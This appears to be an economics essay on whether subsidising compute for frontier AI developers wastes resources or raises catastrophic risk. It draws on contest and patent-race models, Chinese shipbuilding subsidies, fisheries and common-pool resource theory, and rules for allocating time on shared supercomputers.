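Subsidised rivals may still spend more than the prize is worth by accident. According to *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, total spending generally exceeds the prize only when taking part has a fixed cost. Suppose seven rivals enter the example at the same time because none of them can see what the others are planning. They spend about 114 in total, and each loses about 2. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that more overconfidence always brings in more entrants and can also push spending above the prize, although very overconfident rivals put in less effort, presumably because they think a little will be enough.

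People in laboratory versions of the contest tend to spend more than the theory predicts, while real lobbying budgets usually look tiny compared with the value of the favours at stake.

### Paying for entry or for compute

Now suppose the public pays 3 of each rival's entry cost of 4. Each rival then pays only 1 to enter, so the number of rivals rises to √(100/1) = 10. They spend 90 on compute, and their entry costs come to 40, of which the public pays 30. Total spending is 130.

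If the public instead pays half the price of every unit of compute, each rival buys twice as much. Each still pays the same amount for the same one-in-five chance of winning, so its profit doesn't change and no newcomer has a reason to enter. The five rivals together use compute worth 160 and spend 20 on entry, for a total of 180.

| What the public pays for | Rivals | Compute | Entry costs | Total | Public money |
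|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 of each entry cost of 4 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 130 | 30 |
| Half of everyone's compute | 5 | 160 | 20 | 180 | 80 |
| Half of one rival's compute | 3 | 80 | 12 | 92 | 24 |

In the two cases where every rival gets the subsidy, the rivals' own spending stays at 100, so the total exceeds the prize by exactly the amount of public money. If the government spent 30 on compute, it would cover about 27 percent of the price, and five rivals would use 110 units in total. If it spent the same 30 on entry, there would be ten rivals, using 90 units in total.

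A use subsidy can also make the compute bill exceed the prize before anyone counts the cost of entry. If the public pays a fraction s of the price, the bill is

V(n − 1)/(n(1 − s)),

which is greater than V whenever s is greater than 1/n. With five rivals that means a subsidy above 20 percent, and with three it means one above 33 percent.

Public programmes are far below these levels. Even the companies' whole pledge to the Genesis Mission equals only about a tenth of Anthropic's annual compute bill. When every rival in the example receives the subsidy, even a small subsidy pushes total spending above the value of the prize, but only slightly.

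An entry subsidy can add more to spending than it costs, because the number of rivals must be a whole number. If the entry cost is 5 instead of 4, only four rivals can cover it. They spend a total of 95 and keep 5 as profit. A subsidy of 1 per rival then brings in a fifth and raises total spending to 105, so 5 of public money adds 10 to spending. With only a handful of frontier developers, this may be the more realistic case. But if newcomers are kept out by something other than money, such as a shortage of experienced researchers, the existing rivals keep a profit that a subsidy must use up before total spending can exceed the prize. Three protected rivals with entry costs of 4 spend a total of about 79, and a use subsidy would have to exceed 24 percent before that total passed 100.

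In the last row of the table, a government subsidises only its own champion. The champion buys 48 units of compute at half price, and only two unsubsidised rivals can still cover the cost of entry. Total spending falls to 92. The champion makes a profit of 32 with 24 of public money, which explains why the policy tempts governments. But other governments can do the same. If they all pay for half of their own champions' compute, total spending is 180 and no one makes a profit, as the third row shows.

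These results assume that doubling a rival's compute doubles its chance of winning, other things being equal. If research advances with the square root of compute, as in Gan's main scenario, R is one half and thirteen rivals enter the unsubsidised contest. They spend only 46 on compute but 52 on entry, so they still use up nearly all of the prize.

### When the supply of compute is fixed

We have assumed so far that suppliers can deliver any amount of compute at a price of 1, but they can't do that within a year or so. Suppose instead that only 80 units exist, the amount that five unsubsidised rivals buy.

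In this contest the rivals spend V(n − 1)/n on compute, whatever the price per unit. If the public pays half, suppliers receive 80 from the rivals and another 80 from the public for the same 80 units, so the market price doubles to 2. Each rival still pays 1 per unit after the subsidy and still gets 16 units, so the race is no faster. Total spending is still 180, but the extra 80 is a transfer to the owners of the chips and data centres and uses no additional chips or electricity.

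Higher prices encourage suppliers to build. If each 1 percent rise in the price eventually increased the supply of compute by 1 percent, the half-price subsidy would raise the price to 1.41 and the supply to 113 units.

An entry subsidy has a different effect when supply is fixed. Ten rivals spend 90 on the same 80 units, so the price rises by 12.5 percent, and each gets 8 units instead of 16. The additional entry costs waste real resources, since the offices, engineers and early experiments mostly duplicate one another. But no rival can train as large a model as before, and the leaders may slow down.

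A government can also reserve compute for people outside the race, such as university biologists. If it reserves 1 percent of the 80 units, the racers spend the same money on the remaining 79.2, and the price rises by about 1.01 percent. Reserving 10 percent would raise the price by about 11 percent. The effect disappears if the biologists would have bought the same compute anyway. When compute is scarce, subsidising people outside the race therefore slows it slightly or not at all.

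### Patent races and excess entry

Developers care about when they finish as well as whether they win, but a raffle model leaves out timing. Economists began to include it in the late 1970s with models of patent races.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm makes a single payment at the start for a constant chance of success in each period, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own success rate divided by the sum of everyone's, as in the raffle. When more firms compete, each invests less, but the first success comes sooner. For example, a lone firm with a success rate of 10 percent a year takes ten years on average. If a second firm joins and each has a rate of 8 percent, the average wait falls to a little over six years.

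Loury also finds that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society because it ignores how its effort reduces the others' chances. If research becomes more productive with scale at first, free entry also brings in too many firms.

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) kept an initial fixed cost but also let each firm spend continuously until one succeeds. In their model, each firm spends faster when it has more rivals. This is probably because all firms stop spending once one succeeds, so a firm with many rivals doesn't expect to pay a high rate for long.

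Frontier developers pay for compute in both ways. Long contracts they can't cancel resemble Loury's single payment, and compute rented by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's ongoing payments. The raffle behaves like Loury's model, since each rival's compute falls from 16 to 9 when the number of rivals goes from five to ten. To the extent that developers can stop paying when they lose, an entry subsidy would speed up the race by more than the example suggests.

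Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies these ideas to three laboratories that choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. He too finds that adding laboratories gives each a stronger reason to race, partly because each counts only its own share of the danger. He assumes that the laboratories spend half of their compute on this research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice, so his results don't measure how strong the contest really is. When he shortens the period of rapid progress to less than about 13 months, no strength produces that choice.

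Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, argue that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition to sell existing products reduces it. A monopolist may also find it worthwhile to act early to keep competitors out. If an AI leader did this by buying more compute, an entry subsidy could raise spending even if nobody entered. Dasgupta and Stiglitz add that firms may research too fast while taking too few risks. Several laboratories might, for instance, hurry to scale up the same method and neglect less certain ideas.

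Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will work, because a second attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* allows for this and still finds that competition can lead to too much duplication. It also finds that an industry can do too much research in total even when each firm does too little, because too many firms enter.

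*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, a 1986 paper by N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston, gives a general explanation of why too many firms may enter a market when each must pay a fixed cost. A newcomer counts all of its sales as a gain, but society gains nothing from the sales it takes from existing firms. Mankiw and Whinston call this business stealing. In the raffle, all of the newcomers' gains come from business stealing. When five rivals become ten, the newcomers win half the time, and each of those wins would otherwise have gone to one of the original five. Outside the raffle, newcomers may add value by offering something different. Mankiw and Whinston show that the benefit of this variety can offset business stealing, and that a market can even end up with too few firms.

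In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz model firms that choose how many projects to run and how much effort to put into each. In their model, the total amount of research is the same however many firms there are, and it is less than society would want. If the AI industry worked like this, an entry subsidy would change who does the research but not how much is done.

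### What happened when China subsidised shipbuilding

The models' predictions differ partly because they assume different costs and kinds of competition, so evidence from a real subsidy is valuable. There is no comparable study of compute subsidies, but the evidence from shipbuilding is unusually detailed. China subsidised entry, investment and production in that industry at the same time, and *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates the effects of each.

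The study uses data on individual shipyards in China, Japan and South Korea from 1998 to early 2014. China did not publish most of its subsidies, so the study infers them from how Chinese yards behaved. When production, investment or the number of new yards suddenly rose by more than prices and other conditions could explain, the model attributes the difference to lower costs, and hence to government support. The study then simulates the industry up to 2050 with and without different subsidies, so its results depend on the model as well as the data.

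China's support for shipbuilding from 2006 to 2013 came to an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), compared with industry revenue of about 1,360 billion yuan. Entry subsidies, such as cheap coastal land and quick licences, made up 431 billion yuan of the support and cut the average cost facing a potential entrant by between a half and two thirds, depending on the province. With all the subsidies, 143 yards entered over the period and investment was 80 billion yuan, compared with 64 yards and 33 billion yuan in the simulation without them. China's share of the world market rose from 29 to 42 percent, but about 70 percent of its extra production replaced ships that Japanese and Korean yards would have built.

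The table shows how much each yuan of subsidy added to the Chinese industry's revenue and profit over the whole simulation. A profit figure below 1.00 means the yards gained less than the government spent.

| Subsidy in place | Extra revenue per yuan | Extra profit per yuan | Share going to yards more efficient than the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment only | 1.53 | 0.74 | 68% |
| Production only | 1.53 | 0.50 | 82% |
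| Entry only | 0.66 | 0.32 | 49% |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.18 | not given |

Entry subsidies did worst because they attracted small, high-cost Chinese shipyards that would otherwise have stayed out. Production and investment subsidies went mainly to efficient yards, which could use the money to grow and lower their costs. Combining all three did worse than any one alone, because the entry subsidies brought in weak yards and the others helped them survive. After the financial crisis many yards sat idle, and in 2009 the government stopped approving new ones. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

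The return on subsidies also depended on when they were given and which yards received them. Barwick and colleagues calculate that support for production and investment during the boom of 2006–08 would have returned 0.38 yuan of profit per yuan spent, compared with 0.70 during the slump that followed. Support returned less in the boom because yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. Temporary support for the 50 most profitable yards returned 0.75, compared with 0.47 for permanent support for every yard. But only 31 of the 56 yards the government chose for priority support were among the 56 that the model ranked as most profitable.

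As the raffle predicts, most of the subsidy did not end up as profit for the yards, but they kept more of it than the raffle predicts. With free entry, rivals in the raffle keep none of the subsidy because they compete for a fixed prize, whereas the shipyards could also sell more ships. The raffle also treats all rivals as equal, so it leaves out the harm that entry subsidies do by attracting weak ones.

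AI differs from shipbuilding in ways that could make subsidies work better. Most of the Chinese yards built types of ship that the industry had known how to make for decades, and the study found no evidence that yards learned from experience or from one another. AI developers clearly learn from one another. The shipyards also had little power over prices, so a national champion could capture few profits from abroad. The finding about booms seems more likely to apply to AI. Today's compute subsidies arrive when chips are scarce and suppliers are already expanding, which is when subsidies are likely to achieve the least.

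### The prize is smaller than the social value

A defender of subsidies can reply that the rent understates the value of the research, because customers usually gain more than they pay and imitators copy the winner's discoveries. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2 percent of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If a prize of 100 were 2.2 percent of an innovation's total value, the innovation would be worth about 4,500 to society, far more than the 180 spent to get it.

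Spending above the rent isn't necessarily wasteful. Gan's model and the raffle both leave out customers' gains, so neither can show that a race is bad for society as a whole. But the innovation would probably have arrived without the subsidy, so the subsidy's benefit is only what it adds, such as earlier arrival, a better product or a lower price.

If people discount the future at 5 percent a year, getting an innovation worth 4,500 one month sooner is worth about 19. The half-price subsidy cost 80, so it would have to bring the innovation forward by a little over four months to be worthwhile. If supply can expand, the subsidy doubles each rival's compute. Under Gan's assumptions, doubling research compute shortens an 18-month programme by about 3.6 months, which is worth about 69. That is slightly less than the subsidy cost, though at a discount rate of 6 percent the benefit would slightly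 exceed the cost. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the shared hazard. If supply is fixed, the subsidy adds no compute, so even a large social value doesn't justify it.

Nordhaus's figure is also an average over a whole economy and half a century, and it includes many inventions that nobody was racing to make. When several companies are a few months apart, the public gains much less from one of them winning than from the technology itself. A sixth frontier developer could therefore add quite little social value even if the social value of AI is enormous.

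The benefits of a subsidy to others can be large and still fall short of its cost, as they did in shipbuilding. Between 2006 and 2013, subsidies raised Chinese yards' gross profits by 153 billion yuan and saved the world's shipowners 290 billion through lower prices, while Japanese and Korean yards lost 144 billion. The net gain of about 300 billion yuan was less than half of the 624 billion in subsidies, although it leaves out any use of the yards after 2013. Trade may have brought further gains. Barwick and colleagues estimate that cheaper shipping raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, against average subsidies of $11.3 billion a year. But that is the value of the goods traded. The benefit to buyers and sellers would have been only a fraction of it, and Barwick and colleagues do not estimate that benefit.

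## Is frontier compute a common-pool resource?

Unlike a raffle prize, which has a fixed size, a fish stock shrinks when too many people fish it. The idea of a shared pool that subsidised developers will drain in the same way fits chips rather badly, but it fits some of the other things that AI developers share.

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and each person's use leaves less for others. Fish in the open sea meet both conditions. A loaf of bread meets only the second, since a baker can refuse to hand it over, while a lighthouse meets only the first, since any passing ship can use the light without dimming it for others. Both conditions are matters of degree. For example, anglers can be kept off a long river, but only with difficulty.

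### How an open fishery loses its rent

The theory grew out of fieldwork by the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon, who surveyed Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for the government in 1951. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs his research from his publications and letters. Gordon found that catches had not risen in years, although there were many more fishermen and traps, particularly for lobster.

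*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) gives a general explanation of why an open fishery yields no rent. A fisherman deciding whether to join looks at the average catch per boat, because that is what he can expect to land. He ignores how much he will reduce the catch of other boats. New boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat.

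In Gordon's equations the fish population P falls as the total catch L rises, and the catch depends on both the population and the fishing effort E:

P = a − bL and L = cEP.

Together they give L = acE/(1 + bcE), so extra effort always increases the catch, but by less and less. Three years later the biologist Milner Schaefer connected the model to how fish populations grow. In his version, too much fishing leaves so few fish to breed that the catch declines. Parent and colleagues credit Schaefer, not Gordon, with properly joining the economics to the biology.

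Suppose, following Schaefer, that E units of effort land a catch worth 10E − E² and that each unit costs 4. The rent is

(10E − E²) − 4E = 6E − E²,

which is highest when E is 3. The catch is then worth 21, the effort costs 12, and the rent is 9. Under open access, boats keep coming as long as the average catch per unit, 10 − E, is worth more than 4. They stop at 6 units, when the catch and the costs are both 24. Effort has doubled, the catch has risen by only a seventh, and the rent is gone.

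If the government now pays 2 of the cost of each unit of effort, boats enter until 10 − E equals 2, which raises effort to 8. The catch falls to 16 while the full cost rises to 32. The subsidy of 16 exactly covers the loss, so the fishermen earn no more than before.

The loss depends on who is allowed to fish. If entry is closed and n identical users each choose their own effort, their total effort is n(10 − c)/(n + 1), where c is the cost they pay per unit of effort.

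| Who may fish | Subsidy per unit | Effort | Catch | Full cost | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 0 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| One owner | 2 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Five users | 0 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Five users | 2 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 26.7 | −4.4 |
| Anyone | 0 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Anyone | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | −16 |

The same subsidy destroys 1 unit of value when a single owner controls the fishery, 9.4 units when five users share it, and 16 units when anyone can enter. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and high barriers to entry, so it is probably closest to the rows for five users.

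### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where he imagined a pasture open to all. Each herder keeps the whole gain from another animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail and proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and legal limits. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) pointed out in a review of the evidence that Hardin did not mention Gordon in the essay.

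Economists have objected to Hardin's diagnosis. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay conceptually flawed because it blames free choice in a world of limited capacity rather than rights of use that exclude nobody. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop complained in 1975 that economists were confusing common property with open access. A village that owns a pasture together can keep strangers out and limit how many cows its members bring, so the pasture is a common-pool resource without being open to everyone.

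The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed how often this happens. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. Her group also coded case studies of inshore fishermen and found that 33 of 44 groups had rules about who could fish where and how. She, Roy Gardner and James Walker ran laboratory experiments in which eight people could invest tokens in a shared pool. The group earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64, but people who could not talk to each other invested even more. When they could talk, they invested less and earned more, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises.

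Ostrom found no particular rule that explained success everywhere, but she identified eight broad features that lasting arrangements tended to share, which she called design principles. They include clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that start small. A later review of about a hundred studies found that two thirds supported the principles. This support is only moderately strong because researchers chose which communities to study, and communities that destroyed their resource long ago left fewer records.

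### Paying people to fish

Fishing is the best-studied case of governments subsidising entry to a shared pool. Mallory, Sumaila and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies*, estimate that these subsidies total $35.4 billion a year. Some of this money pays for useful work such as managing fish stocks, but about $22 billion, equal to about 17 percent of the value of the world's catch, directly encourages more fishing, for example by making fuel cheaper. More than 80 percent of the subsidies go to large industrial fleets.

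The fishery example exaggerates the problem, because its subsidy equals the whole value of the catch. Real subsidies are about 17 percent of that value, which in the example would mean a subsidy of 0.58 per unit. This would raise effort under open access from 6 to about 6.6, lower the catch from 24 to 22.5 and cause a loss of 3.8. Many real fisheries also have quotas or licences, which reduce the damage further where governments enforce them.

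The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022) is the main international attempt to limit such subsidies. It took almost two decades of effort and came into force on 15 September 2025, once two thirds of the organization's members had ratified it. According to the World Resources Institute's *WTO Agreement to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Enters into Force* (2025), it bans subsidies for illegal or unreported fishing, for fishing on the unregulated high seas, and for fishing overfished stocks unless measures are in place to rebuild them.

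The fisheries agreement does not ban subsidies that simply add boats. The South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) criticises the omission because these payments create too much fishing capacity. Governments meant to deal with them in a further agreement. According to USTR, the American trade negotiator's office, the present agreement lapses if governments fail to adopt fuller rules within four years of its start date, unless they decide otherwise. In March 2026 ministers recommitted to completing the fuller rules but did not complete them, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute.

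One obstacle in the WTO talks on fishing subsidies is a proposed exemption for countries that can show their fish stocks are healthy. Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) reports the objection that rich countries could show this much more easily because they have the best monitoring. A treaty on compute subsidies could have the same problem, because the countries and companies with the most expertise would be best able to certify that their own models were safe.

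Trade law also defines a subsidy as support from a government or public body. A compute treaty that used this definition would cover Shenzhen's payments but not Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, which are far larger. The fisheries agreement relies on counting fish, but there is no accepted way to tell when the AI race has too many developers.

### What exactly do developers share?

Four things could play the part of the fish. Published knowledge makes a useful contrast, because it is equally open but doesn't run out.

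| What developers share | Is it hard to exclude users? | Does one user's take leave less? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold at a price | No | Yes | Private good |
| Free compute rationed by queue | Not once they have an account | Yes | Common pool among approved users |
| The prize for winning the race | Fairly, wherever the law lets anyone enter | Yes | Close to a common pool |
| The risk society can bear | Yes | Yes, if there is a limit | Common pool, but with no agreed limit |
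| Published knowledge | Yes | No | Public good |

When a developer buys a chip-hour, nobody else can use it, and the cloud company can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. Compute sold at a price is therefore a private good, like bread. A large order may raise the price for other buyers, but the sellers gain what those buyers lose. In a fishery, by contrast, an extra boat reduces the other boats' catch, and nobody gains what they lose.

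Free compute is different because no price limits demand. Suppose a free cluster finishes 100 jobs a day, and every job loses $10 of its value with each day of delay. If the next researcher deciding whether to join the queue has a job worth $50, people will keep joining until the wait is five days. Delay then destroys $5,000 of value a day, and the last researcher to join gains nothing. A price of $50 a job would keep out the same people, and the money could buy more chips. Yoram Barzel analysed this kind of waste in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). The waste is smaller if researchers can do other work while they wait. A price would also shut out students with good ideas and no money, and giving them access is often the reason for making the cluster free.

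A crowded cluster recovers more quickly than an overfished fishery because today's jobs don't use up tomorrow's chip-hours. Bad management wastes chip-hours, since any that go unused are lost, but it cannot make a cluster collapse as a fish stock can.

### The prize as a fishing ground

The prize for winning the race meets both conditions fairly well. No one needs permission to try for the lead in AI, although few can afford it, and whatever one developer wins is no longer available to the others.

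The race and a common-pool resource also share the same algebra. In Ostrom's experiments, a person who put x tokens into a pool that held X tokens received the share x/X of its total return F(X). In the fishery, F(X) is the value of the catch. If F(X) is a constant V, each person receives Vx/X, which is the payoff in the raffle. The race is thus a fishery whose total catch doesn't depend on the number of boats. Extra effort changes only who gets the fish, so all effort beyond the first small amount is wasted unless it makes the prize bigger or brings it sooner.

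Reaching the prize sooner can also be wasteful. Barzel's *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) treats an undeveloped invention as an unowned resource that goes to whoever develops it first. Suppose an innovation costs 100 whenever someone makes it, its yearly benefits grow by 4 percent a year as its market expands, and the interest rate is 8 percent. Waiting a year saves 8 in interest and gives up that year's benefit, so the best time to innovate is when the benefit reaches 8 a year. Future benefits are then worth 8/(0.08 − 0.04) = 200, which leaves a rent of 100 after the cost of the innovation.

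A company that waits until then will lose the rent to a rival that moves a little earlier, and that rival could lose it to another that moves earlier still. So someone innovates as soon as the benefits just cover the cost of 100, which happens when they reach 4 a year. At 4 percent growth, that is about 17 years too early. The rent disappears even though only one company spent anything. If the government pays half the cost, someone will innovate when the benefits are 2 a year, another 17 years earlier. Society then pays 100 for benefits worth 50, and the loss again equals the subsidy.

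AI developers have an extra reason to wait, because falling chip prices make the same training run cheaper each year. But in the example, the innovator receives all the benefits. If most of them go to customers and imitators instead, even racing companies may move too late. With the 2.2 percent share that Nordhaus estimated for American innovators, racing companies would wait until the innovation was worth 182 a year to society, although the best time to innovate was when it was worth 8. Barzel's argument is therefore strongest for inventions that mainly benefit the winner or do harm by arriving early.

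Edmund Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977) compares patents with mineral claims in the American West, where a prospector who found signs of ore could claim the land before proving it was worth mining. He could then dig at a sensible pace without neighbours digging beside him. Kitch argued that a broad patent granted early does the same for an invention, since its owner can coordinate later work and prevent duplication. The equivalent in AI would be an exclusive licence for one company or consortium to work at the frontier. An entry subsidy does the opposite, because it pays more companies to work there.

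Kitch's critics made three replies, and each bears on that licence. Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith argued in 1980 that companies would race to obtain the claim and waste the rent at an earlier stage. AI companies might likewise spend heavily to be ahead when a government chose its licensee. Robert Merges and Richard Nelson, in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (1990), examined industries such as early cars and aircraft and found that broad patents had often held up improvements. They thought that several rivals would explore more possibilities than one owner. John Duffy noted in 2004 that patents last for a fixed time, so a race to claim them early also makes them expire early, and the public recovers part of what the racers waste. The public would not recover this waste in AI, because the leader's advantage has no expiry date.

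### The risk that society can bear

Suppose people would accept at most a 2 percent chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe. Four developers that each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing one would use up nearly all of this allowance. A fifth would raise the total to just under 2.5 percent unless the others became more careful. The developers would share the allowance much as countries share the carbon dioxide they can emit before warming passes a chosen limit.

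The allowance is a pool only if somebody sets a limit. Without one, a careless developer makes everyone less safe but doesn't stop another from being careless too, so the risks add up. No government has set a limit for AI, and nobody could measure whether developers kept to one. For now, the pool is a way of thinking about what a limit would do, but the shared hazard exists with or without one. Models of that hazard, which describe how each developer's care responds to another competitor, are a separate matter.

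Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues approach the same problem by treating safety as a public good in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's, so each company is tempted to leave the cost to others.

Treating safety as a public good suggests that governments should pay for more of it, while treating risk as a shared pool suggests that they should limit how many developers draw on it and how much each may take. A compute subsidy for safety work fits the first approach but may undermine the second if it also helps recipients build stronger models. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which they call safety-capability entanglement. Sharing a safety method can also spread capabilities, and some safety measures may need very capable models.

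They also describe one way out of the free-rider problem. A country or company may have so much at stake that it pays for safety even if no one else does, just as a shipping company with most of the traffic in a harbour might pay for the lighthouse. The United States and China may each be large enough to do this. But a large country acting alone may speed up the race if its rivals see its precautions as an attempt to keep its lead.

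### Why knowledge is different

Anyone can use a published research result, just as anyone can fish the high seas, but one laboratory's use of the method in a DeepSeek paper leaves no less of it for others. The risk with knowledge is that too few people produce and publish it. Subsidies are the textbook remedy for that problem, but in an open fishery they make overfishing worse.

Using an open model still takes compute. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, considers when an AI system should count as a digital public good, which roughly means open software or data that serves development. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that people can be free to use an open model and still find it out of reach, because the data, compute and expertise it needs are concentrated elsewhere. No AI system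 had formally qualified as a digital public good at the time of the report. The report's recommendations include a plan for public-interest access to compute, which would cover running models as well as building them.

Knowledge can also speed up the use of a shared pool. Sharing a map of the best fishing grounds doesn't use up the map, but it helps fishermen catch more fish. Published AI methods similarly make it cheaper to compete for the prize and easier to add to the common risk.

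### How a shared cluster keeps order

The US Department of Energy owns Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and scientists who publish their results can use it for free. Expert panels judge applications to its largest allocation programme, INCITE, which awards up to 60 percent of the computing time. Researchers regularly request more than twice as much time as INCITE can grant.

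Each successful project receives a budget of hours, and its jobs then wait in a queue. The largest jobs move forward as if they had already waited eight days, because the machine exists for work that smaller machines can't do. A project that exceeds its budget can keep running jobs, but the scheduler treats them as if they had arrived 30 days later. If the project uses more than 125 percent of its budget, the delay becomes a year. To discourage hoarding, INCITE can take back up to three quarters of the unused hours from a project that has used less than a tenth of its budget by the start of September.

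Ostrom would have recognised several of these rules, although she drew her principles from farmers and fishermen.

| Design principle | A shared cluster such as Frontier | Developers who share a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits to the group and the resource | Holds | Fails: newcomers can enter, and nobody knows how much risk is tolerable |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Holds in part: the rules suit the machine, but users pay nothing | Fails: developers keep the profits and share the danger with everyone |
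| Users help to make the rules | Holds in part: users advise, the government decides | Fails: most of the people at risk have no say |
| Monitoring of users and resource | Holds: the scheduler records every job | Holds in part: outsiders can estimate compute but not risk |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Holds | Fails for a catastrophe, could hold for skipped safety tests |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Holds: staff can grant exceptions | Fails across borders |
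| Outside authorities let users organise | Matters little, since the government owns the machine | Uncertain: competition law may forbid agreements to slow down |
| Layers of rules for large systems | Holds: programmes, projects and teams each divide their share | Holds in part: company and national rules exist, with little above them |

Unlike a fishing village, the cluster has managers who can close an account in seconds. Its main weakness is that users pay nothing for their hours, so they have little reason to ask for less. The national computing centre at Berkeley gives users a reason to wait their turn by deducting twice as many hours from a project's budget for jobs that jump the queue, and more still from projects that do so often.

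In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019), Jeon and colleagues followed about 96,000 jobs that Microsoft's teams ran on one of the company's shared clusters over 75 days. Chips assigned to jobs were busy only about 52 percent of the time on average, and jobs that failed or that users stopped early took up 55 percent of the chip time. Much of this isn't wasteful, because researchers often stop a training run once they can see that it won't work, and chips sit idle while jobs spread across several machines wait for data. Without a similar cluster whose users paid, nobody can say how much of the waste came from free access.

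### Could developers govern their shared hazard?

Frontier developers have some of the conditions that helped Ostrom's communities. They are few, their leaders know one another, and they can talk. Her experiments suggest that talking alone can increase cooperation more than economists used to expect.

But the participants in those experiments could see the pool's total return after every round and try again. Farmers who misjudge an irrigation rule get a poor harvest and correct the rule the next year. Developers could learn this way from small accidents, but not from the permanent loss of human control that Gan has in mind. Small penalties are also hard to apply to a risk that nobody can observe, so they would have to depend on things inspectors can check, such as whether a company ran a required test or used more compute than it declared.

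The principle that costs should match benefits is the hardest to satisfy. In a fishing village, overfishing mostly harms the people who do it. In the AI race, developers and their investors receive the gains from winning, but a catastrophe would also harm billions of people who never took part. Even under a perfect agreement with each other, developers might therefore accept more risk than the public would. The agreement would protect them from each other's carelessness, but they would still weigh their own profits against only their own share of the harm.

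Subsidies make such agreements harder to keep because they bring in new entrants, each of which has to learn the rules and earn the others' trust. A government that has paid for a national champion is also unlikely to want it to hold back. A subsidy could help if it went only to developers that accepted inspection, since the government could then withdraw cheap compute as a penalty. The penalty would work best on smaller developers, because the leaders can pay for their own compute.

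### Chips are not fish

The main objection to the comparison is that the supply of chips grows with demand. More fishing effort eventually leaves fewer fish, but more demand for chips pays for new factories, power stations and research into better chips. In the example, open access is wasteful only because of the −E² term. If the catch were worth 10E, one boat would take nothing from another. Over several years, the supply of compute is closer to this second case, and large orders may even lower the price for everyone as manufacturers gain experience.

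The objection holds for compute that developers buy. A subsidy can still be wasteful, but for the ordinary reason that people use more of something when others pay for it.

Some inputs to new supply are closer to a commons, however. One example is the queue for connection to a power grid. Because applying costs little, companies sometimes request connections in several places for a single data centre, which delays everyone behind them. Deposits and deadlines can largely solve this, much as Frontier's rules discourage hoarding.

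Growth in the chip supply doesn't solve the problem of the prize or of the shared risk. More chips let every developer work faster, but they don't add to the advantage of being first unless the better models also enlarge the market. They also let developers build more dangerous models sooner. By contrast, safety research that makes each model less dangerous would let more developers work within the same limit on shared risk.

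## Does cheaper compute make developers more or less careful?

Developers can use compute to make AI systems safer as well as more capable. When compute gets cheaper and the number of developers stays the same, each developer can afford more of both kinds of work, and the risk of a catastrophe depends on which has the greater effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models this choice. In their model, a single inequality determines whether cheaper compute makes the race safer or more dangerous.

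### How the model works

Each developer buys X units of compute at a price r. It uses Xₚ of them to improve performance, which decides who wins the race, and the remaining Xₛ to improve safety. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. Using 1 percent more compute for performance raises performance by about β percent, and α is the equivalent figure for safety. Each 1 percent rise in performance cuts the odds of safety by about θ percent, so θ measures the strength of the trade-off between safety and performance. θ can be zero or negative if customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

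Jensen and colleagues chose these formulas because the performance of AI models has tended to follow them in experiments. They had much less evidence that safety follows the same formulas.

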